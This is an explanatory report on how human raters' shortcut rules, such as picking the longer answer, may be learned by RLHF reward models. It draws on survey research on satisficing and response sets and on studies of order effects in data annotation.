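# Raters' shortcut rules and what reward models learn from them

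## How do raters' choices become a reward model, and where could a shortcut enter?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. To build one, developers of chatbots and other AI systems show paid workers two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, a task called a pairwise comparison. They fit the model to many thousands of these choices, then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. This report uses "rater" for the workers whom RLHF papers call annotators, labelers, evaluators or crowd workers.

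The method exists because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer has to specify the reward by hand, and that a badly specified reward encourages behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer intended. The method replaces the hand-written reward with one learned from human comparisons. If raters weigh each answer against their instructions, the reward model has a chance of capturing what they value, but if they decide by a quicker rule, it may learn that rule instead.

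### One rater, forty pairs

Ines, an invented rater, works from home and earns a fixed sum per comparison. Her instructions ask her to prefer the answer that is more accurate and more useful to the person asking. The first prompt is about withholding rent from a landlord. One answer is long and cites a legal deadline, and the other is four sentences. Ines looks up the deadline, finds that it does not exist, and picks the short answer. This takes her nine minutes. By the fortieth pair, she is tired and behind on her hourly earnings. The prompt asks what caused a nineteenth-century banking panic. One answer has three paragraphs and the other has eight, and she picks the longer one without finishing either.

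Length is a *cue*, which is a feature of an answer that is easy to notice. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone are also cues. Ines used a *shortcut rule* on the fortieth pair. A rater adopts such a rule without being told to, and uses it to choose by one or a few cues instead of weighing what the task asks for. Survey researchers have a related idea, satisficing, which means giving a good-enough answer without doing the full mental work. Ines's *considered judgement* is the choice she would make with enough time, information and attention to the stated criteria. She gave it on the first pair, but nobody, including Ines, knows what it would have been on the fortieth.

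A rater who uses length as a shortcut may well pick the same answer they would have picked after careful reading. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the person needed, and then the shortcut produces a good label. A preference for length also doesn't prove that anyone took a shortcut, since a rater can read both answers carefully and conclude that the extra detail is worth having. The shortcut causes trouble in pairs where careful judgement would favor the other answer, and the label looks the same whichever method the rater used.

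### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public description of the full pipeline. It covers how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by a screening test, and wrote detailed instructions for each task. The prompts came from the company's customers and from the contractors themselves. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. This collects comparisons quickly, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

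The team then fitted a reward model to these pairs, starting from a language model with 6 billion parameters and replacing its last layer so that it output a single number. In the final stage, the AI system wrote answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the system towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Raters did not judge each new answer at this stage, but influenced the reward through the fitted score.

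The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians published in 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The formula is P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives it 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for current practice, compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation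 to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

Fitting runs the formula backwards. Nobody observes r; the developers have only a pile of records of which answer won. For each record they compute a penalty,

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and adjust the reward model's parameters to make the average penalty small. If the model already puts the winner two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13. If it puts the winner two points behind, the penalty is about 2.13, and the parameters move accordingly.

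The formula contains no term for how the rater decided. Ines spent nine minutes on the comparison about the tenancy deadline and only glanced at the one about the banking panic, but both go in as one winner and one loser, with equal weight. Two raters who make the same choices for different reasons therefore produce identical training data. Training also tends to discard the strength of a preference. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an early interface at the AI company Anthropic let raters answer on an eight-point scale, but training still used only which side won.

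Christiano and colleagues allowed for one kind of human error. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, with either option equally likely, so the predicted probability of any choice never rises above 95%. This accounts for accidental mistakes, which can go either way, but not for a preference for longer answers, which always pushes in the same direction. With no separate term for that preference, the fit can account for it only through r, the quantity that is supposed to represent quality.

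The raters in that 2017 experiment compared pairs of clips of simulated robots and video games, each one or two seconds long. They took three to five seconds per answer on average and worked through several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. For clips that short, speed is hardly evidence of carelessness. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which is not quite what the game's own score counts, and the system trained on their choices beat a standard one trained on the real score. Raters' own rules can therefore help, and whether a rule does harm depends on the behaviour that results when a system is optimised strongly for it.

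### The openings for a shortcut

Commercial raters of chatbot answers have many opportunities to take shortcuts. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list limited time, fading attention and lack of interest among the sources of rater error, and say that payment per example rewards cutting corners. They add that different raters can make the same kind of mistake. For example, asking raters to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers with little content. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general treatment of the field, describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and says that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. These are good reasons to expect shortcuts, but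 they don't show how common shortcuts are.

Whether a label reflects a considered judgement depends on the criteria the rater was given. For InstructGPT, when helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI gave priority to helpfulness in the training data but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater in the training stage who let a doubtful statement pass because the answer was otherwise more helpful may have been following instructions rather than being careless.

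A reward model can also learn a cue even when raters aren't tired. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model whose text tends to be correct when it sounds confident. Even if raters pay full attention and reward correctness, the reward model may learn to reward confidence. So the fact that a reward model scores confident answers higher is not, by itself, evidence of how its raters worked.

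### Where human comparisons still matter in 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program instead of a rater to check the result against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this approach and also rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. An AI judge marks each criterion and combines the marks into a score. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, because collecting good comparisons costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

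Developers still use human comparisons for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply to almost anything but can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome to check. Advice, explanation and most conversation have no such outcome. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model that started from a 72-billion-parameter language model and learned from human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, much as InstructGPT's did. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the training material for its Gemini models. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that workers on data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks.

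Methods that appear to have replaced human choices can still depend on them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) presents a system in which one model writes a rubric and another uses it to grade answers. Training rewards both models for ranking pairs of answers in the same order as people did. If those people tended to pick the longer answer, a rubric that favoured length would earn more reward.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the comparisons behind the systems most people use, and must rely on public datasets, older models and experiments.

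### Four claims, and two kinds of rule

The worry that Ines illustrates is really a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Raters take shortcuts. At least some of the time they decide by a cue when the task asks for more.
- The shortcuts settle into rules during the work. Ines's fortieth choice might have been a lapse. If she does the same on the forty-first pair and is still doing it on the two-hundredth, she has acquired a rule.
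- Many raters share the same shortcuts, leaning the same way.
- Reward models learn the shortcuts as if they were values, so that an answer gains score for being long, and not only for what the length usually brings with it.

A *settled rule* is a shortcut rule that one rater comes to apply consistently while working. A *shared rule* is one that many raters apply in the same direction, whether or not they know of each other. Both make labels more regular, so they are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other, and they affect the data differently.

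Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 raters each label the same number of pairs. Twenty always pick the longer answer and twenty always pick the shorter. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would learn next to nothing about quality, but it would not learn to favour length either, since the longer answer wins half the time. Now suppose instead that all 40 judge carefully on four pairs in five, and on the fifth are in a hurry and pick the longer answer. If length has no bearing on quality in these pairs, the longer answer wins half of the careful comparisons and all of the hurried ones, or 60% of the total. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives the longer answer a lead of about 0.4 points, even though every rater judged most pairs carefully.

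So shortcuts can do harm even if raters never settle into fixed rules. Settling is enough to cause harm only if most of the rules favor the same kind of response, or if one rater with a strong habit supplies a large share of the labels. Settling still matters because an observer might be able to find a steady habit in one person's record, whereas an occasional lapse is hard to tell from an honest difference of opinion.

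Raters may agree because they share values or because they share shortcut rules, and their rate of agreement does not show which. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other raters, which would happen whether the raters shared standards or a weakness for long answers. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate set, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Their comparisons may have been easier, or they may have relied on simpler criteria.

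## What does survey research say about people who answer without full effort?

Survey researchers had Ines's problem long before reward models existed. They give long questionnaires to people who may be tired or bored, and they can rarely check an answer against the truth. Since the 1940s, they and the designers of psychological tests have studied what people do when they stop trying. Most of this work bears on the claim that raters take shortcuts, and some on whether the shortcuts become steady habits.

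### Four stages, and how people skimp on them

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend more, less or the same on public transport. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four stages. The respondent interprets the question (do roads count?), retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings (such as the memory of a crowded bus), combines them into a judgement, and reports it by choosing an option.

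The psychologist Jon Krosnick used these stages in 1991 to explain poor answers. He and Duane Alwin had borrowed the idea of satisficing, settling for a good-enough answer, from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts and colleagues, 2019), a review of the research that followed, describes the weak and strong forms that Krosnick distinguished. In *weak satisficing*, respondents go through all four stages carelessly. They remember the crowded bus, forget the tax bill and answer. In *strong satisficing*, they skip retrieval and integration and choose something that looks reasonable without consulting their own views.

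Krosnick tied each form of satisficing to behaviours that researchers can count. Weak satisficers take the first option that seems acceptable. They also tend to agree with the statement in a question, because they think of reasons in favour first and stop before they reach the reasons against. Strong satisficers give every item in a grid the same rating, say "don't know" when they could have formed a view, favour keeping things as they are, or pick at random.

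According to the theory, people satisfice more when the task is hard, when they are less able to do it, and when they care less about doing it well. Krosnick wrote this as a ratio:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The formula is loose, since motivation has no natural unit and the ratio can exceed 1, but Krosnick does use it to claim that the causes multiply. Suppose, with invented values, that every weight is 1. For a keen respondent whose ability times motivation is 10, raising the difficulty from 2 to 4 raises the chance of satisficing from 20% to 40%. For a bored respondent with a product of 5, the same change raises it from 40% to 80%. The harder question adds twice as much risk when the person is bored, which statisticians call an interaction. If this holds for raters, a difficult prompt at the end of Ines's shift is riskier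 than the separate effects of difficulty and fatigue added together would suggest.

### Habits of answering

In papers from 1946 and 1950, Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who worked on educational tests, studied *response sets*, which are habits or temporary dispositions that make people answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets* describes a dozen kinds. For example, people differ in whether they guess or leave a blank when unsure, whether they hurry or check their work, and whether they prefer the ends or the middle of a rating scale. The best-known response set is acquiescence, the tendency to answer "true" or "agree".

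Acquiescence distorts scores, as in a true-false exam with ten true statements and ten false ones. Ada knows all the answers, while Ben knows none and marks everything "true". Both score ten out of ten on the true statements, so those items don't measure who knows more. On the false statements, Ada scores ten and Ben scores zero, a bigger gap than we would expect if he had flipped a coin for each answer.

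The example also shows why Cronbach expected response sets to matter most on hard or ambiguous items. Ada knows every answer, so any leaning she has towards "true" doesn't affect her responses, whereas Ben's leaning determines all of his. Most people are somewhere in between and rely on habit when they don't know the answer. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, says that researchers first understood acquiescence this way, as a difference in how often people agree with items they don't know how to answer. *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* makes the same point about response sets in general. By this reasoning, raters would use shortcuts mostly on close pairs and on subjects they don't know.

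Messick's encyclopedia entry distinguishes response sets that last for a single session from those that persist across tests. Krosnick's theory allows for both but puts more weight on circumstances. If a rater prefers long answers because she is tired, the preference should fade after a night's sleep, whereas a stable habit will still be there in her next session.

Cronbach proposed changing the format of a test, making the directions clearer, or correcting the scores afterwards. Messick recommended multiple-choice or forced-choice questions over "true-false" and "yes-no" ones. A pairwise comparison is a forced choice, so developers of reward models already use a format that test designers favour to protect against some of these habits.

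### Changing the order and the length

Survey researchers use split-ballot experiments to find out whether something besides a question's content affects the answers. They divide a sample at random and give each part a different version of the questionnaire. Schuman and Presser (2006), in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, archived the data from more than 200 such experiments in 34 surveys. In one of their best-known experiments, they asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, and about 48% did when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby.

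People can think carefully and still answer differently when the question order changes, so the large 13-point gap isn't obviously due to laziness. Those who have just approved of abortion for a grave medical reason may take the next question to be about cases without one. In terms of the four stages, the earlier question may have changed how they interpreted the later one, or which beliefs they retrieved. An order effect therefore shows that context influenced the answer, but further evidence is needed to show that the respondent made less than a full effort.

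Changing a question's format also changes the answers, and the effect can last. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, examined two experiments in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One added a "don't know" choice to a question about how courts treat criminals, and the other changed the format of an agree-disagree item about women in politics. Both changes affected the answers in 1974, and the effects generally recurred in 1982. Such effects appear in the totals only because respondents tend to shift in the same direction, so the experiments are some evidence for shared rules, at least in surveys.

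Survey questions with two options come closest to what raters do. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2005), Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues studied such questions when an interviewer reads them aloud. Respondents chose the last option more often when the question encouraged them to wait for all the choices before judging than when it led them to start judging earlier. This difference was especially large among the least educated respondents. Where interviewers paused also helped to explain why some questions are prone to the effect and others aren't. The favoured position therefore depends on how people take in the options, even when there are only two. A rater reading two long answers on a screen might favour the first because it was good enough, or the second because it is fresher in memory.

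The length of the whole task matters too. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) invited people in Croatia to a web survey and said it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that 75% of those who expected a 10-minute survey started it, against 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. Galesic and Bosnjak also put the blocks of questions in random order, so the same question came early for some people and late for others. When a question came late, people answered faster, wrote less and gave more uniform ratings. The comparison may understate the decline, because people who had lost patience and quit gave no late answers. In *Data Quality in telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, Roberts and Eva also found lower-quality answers late in telephone interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland.

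A more recent experiment gives less reason to worry. In Austria in 2021, researchers randomly assigned households to a 35-minute or 50-minute version of the European Social Survey (both times approximate). *Surely shorter is better* (2024), a conference presentation, gives the lengths as 182 and 274 questions. The researchers expected people with the longer version to skip more questions and give more identical ratings. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports a slightly higher response rate for the short version and treats this as the exception among its measures, which also covered sample composition and data quality. These results are compatible with those of Galesic and Bosnjak, who compared early answers with late ones, because a decline confined to the last part of a questionnaire can easily disappear when researchers compare whole questionnaires.

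### The case against

By the early 1960s, some psychologists thought that response sets had spoiled much of personality testing. Samuel Messick and Douglas Jackson analysed the MMPI, a widely used true-false personality questionnaire, in samples of students, psychiatric patients and prisoners. They found two underlying factors, which they identified as acquiescence and the wish to give a desirable answer. Together these accounted for 72 to 76% of the variation the scales shared. Messick and Jackson concluded that the main factors in such questionnaires reflected people's style of answering more than the content of the items.

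Leonard Rorer replied in 1965 with a paper that called this "the great response-style myth". He and Lewis Goldberg tested for acquiescence by rewriting items so that they meant the opposite. A person who sleeps well will accept "I sleep well" and reject "I sleep badly", but a person who agrees out of habit will accept both. Rorer and Goldberg concluded from the correlations between the original and reversed scales that acquiescence had a negligible influence on the MMPI. In the same year Jack Block rebuilt the scales so that "true" and "false" answers counted equally, which removed any advantage from agreeing. The main factors still appeared, so they could be real differences in personality. An earlier study, *Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity* (1962), had found that set responses generalized little across different content or item formats,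 which is evidence against the idea that people carry one fixed habit from test to test.

Messick and Jackson rejected the criticism, and psychologists still argue about it. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* offers a way to reconcile much of the evidence. It accepts that response bias is not a major factor on the MMPI but finds that it is one on questionnaires measuring authoritarian attitudes, which use ambiguous items and always count agreement in the same direction. The paper treats the bias as something people do when they are uncertain, which is close to Cronbach's original view. Most people can say whether "I sleep well" is true of them. Choosing the better of two competent essays on how to comfort a grieving friend is much less clear-cut, so Rorer's result offers little reassurance about that kind of judgment.

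Later sceptics questioned whether researchers can identify biased respondents. McGrath and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance in applied assessment*, looked for studies testing whether indicators of bias help to explain when other measures lose accuracy. They found only 41, despite a century of discussion. Morey, in *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, summarises their conclusion as little evidence to support the use of such indicators. Morey disagrees, and argues that the indicators in a personality questionnaire he developed do detect distorted answers. If the indicators are weak, respondents may still be biased, but an answering pattern is less reliable evidence of carelessness than it looks.

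Satisficing theory has a better record, though a mixed one. Roberts and colleagues collected 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of answers between groups. Significant effects appeared in 74% of the articles that examined task difficulty, 68% of those that examined motivation and 61% of those that examined ability. In 32 articles there was no significant main effect at all. The multiplying of causes, which is the most distinctive part of Krosnick's formula, did less well. Of the 64 articles that looked at more than one cause, only half reported an interaction. The record also varies a good deal between behaviours:

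| Behaviour | Articles examining it | With an effect the theory predicts | With an effect in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the first or last option | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Giving identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Answering unusually fast or slowly | 20 | 10 | 8 |

The evidence linking satisficing to favouring an option by its position is fairly consistent. The evidence is about evenly split for agreeing and for giving identical ratings, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that people also agree for personal and cultural reasons unrelated to effort. The evidence for answering quickly is no stronger. Even the stronger results call for some caution, because journals tend to publish positive findings and some of the articles never set out to test the theory. Very few researchers measured satisficing directly,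 for example by asking people how hard they had tried. The rest counted the behaviours and assumed that satisficing caused them. Roberts and colleagues add that when the expected pattern fails to appear, researchers usually conclude that nobody was satisficing in that survey and don't question the theory.

Satisficing can also be common and do little damage. Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019), in *Assessing survey satisficing*, found a lot of it in a survey of 409,721 American school students, but it affected data quality less than they had expected. *Satisficing*, an early statement of the theory by Krosnick and Alwin, found that it can dramatically distort conclusions about how answers relate to one another. An average can stay accurate despite many careless answers if the errors point in different directions. But a reward model depends on the relation between the features of an answer and the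 choices people make, so Krosnick and Alwin's warning is more relevant here.

### From a questionnaire to a pair of AI answers

The four stages also apply to rating, with one large difference. Ines interprets the instructions and the prompt, weighs the evidence and reports a choice, much as a survey respondent does. But the survey respondent retrieves opinions from memory, while Ines has to read two texts and perhaps look up a legal deadline. Most of her effort goes into this stage, so skipping work here saves the most time.

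Raters can also take the first acceptable option, by reading the left-hand answer, finding it good enough and clicking on it. Studies of annotators will have to show how often they do this. If the software places the answers at random, the longer one is on the left half the time, so a rater who always clicks left gives the reward model no overall preference for length.

Such a rater has the same effect as one who chooses at random. Both add noise to the data without biasing it. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, and one choice in five is random. A then wins four-fifths of 88% plus half of the remaining fifth, or about 80%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.4. The reward model's preferences become weaker, but it doesn't learn any new ones.

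The habit of agreeing with statements has no direct counterpart when raters compare two answers, because the pair contains no statement to accept or reject. It could reappear when raters mark "yes" or "no" beside a criterion such as "follows the user's instructions". A preference for answers that agree with the user is different, because the agreement is in the AI system's answer and the rater may have read every word of it. Choosing to keep things as they are also has no counterpart in comparing answers.

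Raters can give identical ratings down a grid when they score each answer separately for accuracy, clarity and tone. In a plain pairwise task, the nearest equivalent is choosing "tie" too readily. A survey's "don't know" option corresponds to a tie or a skip. If the interface offers neither, raters with no opinion still have to choose an answer.

*Response biases*, by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, describes two further habits of people who rate others. Leniency is a tendency to rate everything generously, and the halo effect is a tendency to like or dislike all the features of something, including features one hasn't observed. Leniency doesn't affect a pairwise comparison, because a generous rater is generous to both answers. The halo effect still can, because a rater who sees a tidy layout may assume that the facts are correct too and never check them. Wetzel and colleagues warn that the halo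 effect is hard to detect from scores alone, since good qualities often do go together.

Krosnick's list does not include the rule Ines used on her fortieth pair, which was to pick the longer answer. Most of the behaviours on the list concern the form of the question, such as the position of an option or the wording of a statement, and a researcher can counter them by shuffling or rewording. Length is a property of the answer itself, so shuffling the answers does not remove it. The most similar behaviour in the older research is responding to how desirable a statement sounds instead of what it specifically says. The psychologist Allen Edwards dealt with that by offering people a choice between statements that judges had matched for desirability. Ordinary pairs of AI answers are not matched for length, layout or tone. Survey research therefore gives good reason to expect low effort from raters,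 especially on hard items, but little help in predicting which cue they will rely on.

Raters also work under different conditions from survey respondents. Companies pay raters, give them written criteria, check some of their work and can dismiss them. These conditions should raise motivation and reduce ambiguity, although a fixed sum per comparison also rewards speed. Survey researchers have rarely studied such conditions. Of the 141 articles that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, 4 examined incentives, 8 examined whether respondents had to account for their answers, and 2 examined experience of taking surveys.

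The largest difference between survey respondents and raters may be experience. The longest interviews in the experiments on interview length took about an hour, and people rarely answer the same survey question twice. A rater may make the same kind of choice hundreds of times over days or weeks. A rater who speeds up over that time could be getting bored or getting better at the job.

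## Do raters settle on rules of their own while they work?

Ines's choice on her fortieth pair may have been a lapse or the start of a settled rule. Psychologists have studied how people come to simplify repeated decisions, mostly in laboratory tasks that only partly resemble rating.

### Why repeated decisions get simpler

In experiments published in 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose between gambles when time is short. The payoffs and probabilities were covered on a computer screen, and people had to move the mouse to uncover each figure, so the researchers could record what they looked at and in what order. With a limit of 25 seconds per choice, people mostly worked faster and skipped some of the figures. With 15 seconds, they also tended to switch to comparing the gambles on one attribute at a time instead of weighing up each gamble as a whole.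 The researchers' computer simulations showed that this can be sensible, because a thorough strategy that runs out of time may lead to a worse choice than a simple one that finishes.

On this account, Ines switches to length because she is behind on her earnings, and she should switch back when the pressure lifts. For the habit to last, she would probably have to learn that it earns her more. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed a theory of such learning in 2006. In their experiments, people repeatedly judged which company was the most creditworthy from a list of cues, and got feedback after each choice. The strategy that earned the most was relying on the single best cue for some people and weighing all the cues for others. Over many trials, people tended to move towards whichever strategy earned more in their version of the task.

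In Rieskamp and Otto's model, each strategy has a strength q, and the chance that a person uses it is its share of the total:

P(strategy i) = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Each time a rater uses a strategy, its strength goes up by the payoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines has two strategies, careful reading and picking the longer answer, and that both start at 10. Her payoff, the fee minus the value of her time, is 1 for a careful choice and 3 for a quick one. After ten choices of each kind, careful reading stands at 20 and the quick strategy at 40, so she picks the longer answer two times in three, and the gap keeps growing. Quality checks could reverse this. If checks caught one quick choice in ten and cost her 30 each time, the quick strategy would earn nothing on average.

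The people in those experiments could learn which strategy was accurate because accuracy earned them money, but raters seldom find out whether a label was right. They do know how long each comparison took and what it paid, so the same kind of learning could lead them to the fastest method that their employer tolerates. Consistent with this, Beck's (2025) dissertation on how people label data, *Improving Annotation Quality*, cites a finding that crowd workers who had already completed 20 or more tasks were less likely to take the extra time to give optional reasons for their labels. But workers who stay for 20 tasks may differ from those who leave early, so experience may not be the cause. Beck also describes online forums where crowd workers trade tips for earning money faster, so a rater can start the job with a rule learned from someone else.

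People also rely on a single feature when nobody is hurrying or paying them. In 1987 Douglas Medin, William Wattenmaker and Sarah Hampson asked people to sort drawings into two groups. The drawings formed two families, whose members shared most of their features but had no single feature common to all. Most people ignored the families and sorted by one feature. They paid more attention to the whole set of features when they had a reason to think the features belonged together. So a rater might judge by one cue from the first pair, without being tired. However, the sorting task had no right answer, and raters have written criteria that ought to discourage them from relying on a single feature.

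### Fifty tweets in a row

If raters change their methods as they work, their labels should change too. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in 44,550 judgements of 3,000 tweets. The 908 raters, members of an online panel living in the United States, said whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each rater judged one batch of 50 tweets. The researchers assigned tweets to batches at random and put each batch in random order, so if raters judged the same way throughout, the share of tweets they called hateful should have stayed level from the first position to the fiftieth. But raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

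These shifts are small, and the screen layout mattered more. At the start of a batch, the estimated share of hate speech labels was about 28% when both questions appeared on one screen, and 35% when raters first judged all 50 tweets for offensive language and then went through them again for hate speech. The researchers tested five layouts with two labels each, and the decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations.

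A more serious flaw, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge, is that all 15 raters in a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Each position therefore contains only 60 different tweets, one per batch. If the late positions happened to get milder tweets, the share of tweets labeled hateful would fall even if the raters didn't change. Having 15 people judge each tweet doesn't solve this, because all 15 see the same mild tweet in the same position.

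The published standard error for the decline in hate speech labels is about what one gets by treating all 44,550 labels as independent, but labels for the same tweet tend to agree. If we assume they correlate at 0.4, the real standard error is roughly two and a half times as large. The decline in offensive labels would then be about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the decline in hate speech labels only about 1.5, which could easily be chance.

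Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, but say their data cannot test it. One of their comparisons gives this explanation mixed support. Some raters judged all 50 tweets for hate speech and then the same 50 for offensive language, and others did the reverse. If tired raters flag fewer tweets, each label should be rarer on the second pass. Offensive language labels were rarer at the start of the second pass (54.8%) than at the start of the first (60.5%), but hate speech labels were not (35.0% and 34.2%).

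Even a real decline in flagged tweets would not show that the labels got worse, because several changes could each cause it. Raters might have stopped reading closely, got used to ugly language, learned to tell crude tweets from hateful ones, or adopted a rule, such as calling a tweet hateful only if it contains a slur.

### The influence of the previous item

Some changes in labels depend on what a rater has just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured this influence with a regression:

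Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gold + η

Yₜ is a worker's label for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is the same worker's label for the previous item, Gold is an expert's label for the current item, and η is random error. If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero.

In one task, workers read about two events and said which happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.57. The task had only two possible answers, so the researchers used a logistic version of the regression, in which −0.57 means that giving an answer once cut the odds of giving it again by about 43%. If a worker had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, the chance would be only 36% after the same one. Workers may have expected the two answers to alternate, as gamblers do when they think red is due after a run of black. They may also have exaggerated the contrast between one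 item and the next.

The effect ran the other way when workers scored machine translations from 0 to 100. A high score for one translation tended to raise the score for the next. Mathur and colleagues divided each batch of 100 sentences into thirds, to see whether the influence changed as people worked:

| Workers | β₁, first third | β₁, middle third | β₁, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
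| Moderate | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected for poor quality | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

The influence of the previous item shrank by two-thirds or more during a session for good and moderate workers. Mathur and colleagues think these workers were learning to use the scale. This is some of the best evidence about change during a session, and it shows competent raters improving. The rejected workers did not improve, perhaps because they were not trying hard enough to learn.

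Mathur and colleagues also excluded workers who gave every item in a batch the same answer. Those workers followed a very crude rule, but they may well have started with it rather than settled on it while they worked.

In pairwise comparisons, a rater who expects the better answer to alternate sides would switch between left and right too often. If the answers are placed at random, this only adds noise. Showing every rater the items in the same order is a bigger problem, because they all then make the same errors on the same items. In the translation data, sentences scored higher after a good translation than after a poor one, and averaging the scores of 15 workers removed only about a third of the difference. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

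### Criteria that change with the material

Raters can also change their minds about what they are looking for. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution and say that it can make a person's labels inconsistent. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, gives the example of someone sorting items into "cat" and "not cat" who comes across lions and a cat poster. The person has to decide whether these count as cats, and may decide differently after seeing more cases.

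Amershi reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they gave the same label 81.7% of the time, so about 37 pages changed labels. Random slips would move about as many pages into a category as out of it, but for six of the nine experts, significantly more pages moved in one direction than the other. With 37 changed pages and two possible labels, a split has to be about 25 to 12 to be significant. Random slips would rarely produce such a split, so these six experts had probably changed what they counted as part of the category.

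The researchers also built a tool that let people put doubtful items into named groups and decide later where each group belonged. People who used it revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. Someone trying to save effort would have little reason to revise, so at least some of the inconsistency came from people still working out what they meant.

Raters form some criteria only after they begin grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study of nine practitioners who had built products with language models. They thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while grading the output of a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Their grades helped to choose automatic tests for the rest of the output. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers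 call both changes criteria drift. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

Lowering a standard to suit the output could be a sensible correction or just acceptance of poor output. Either way, the participants had to look closely at the output before changing their minds. They also had difficulty stating criteria in advance. One who chose criteria before grading anything said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

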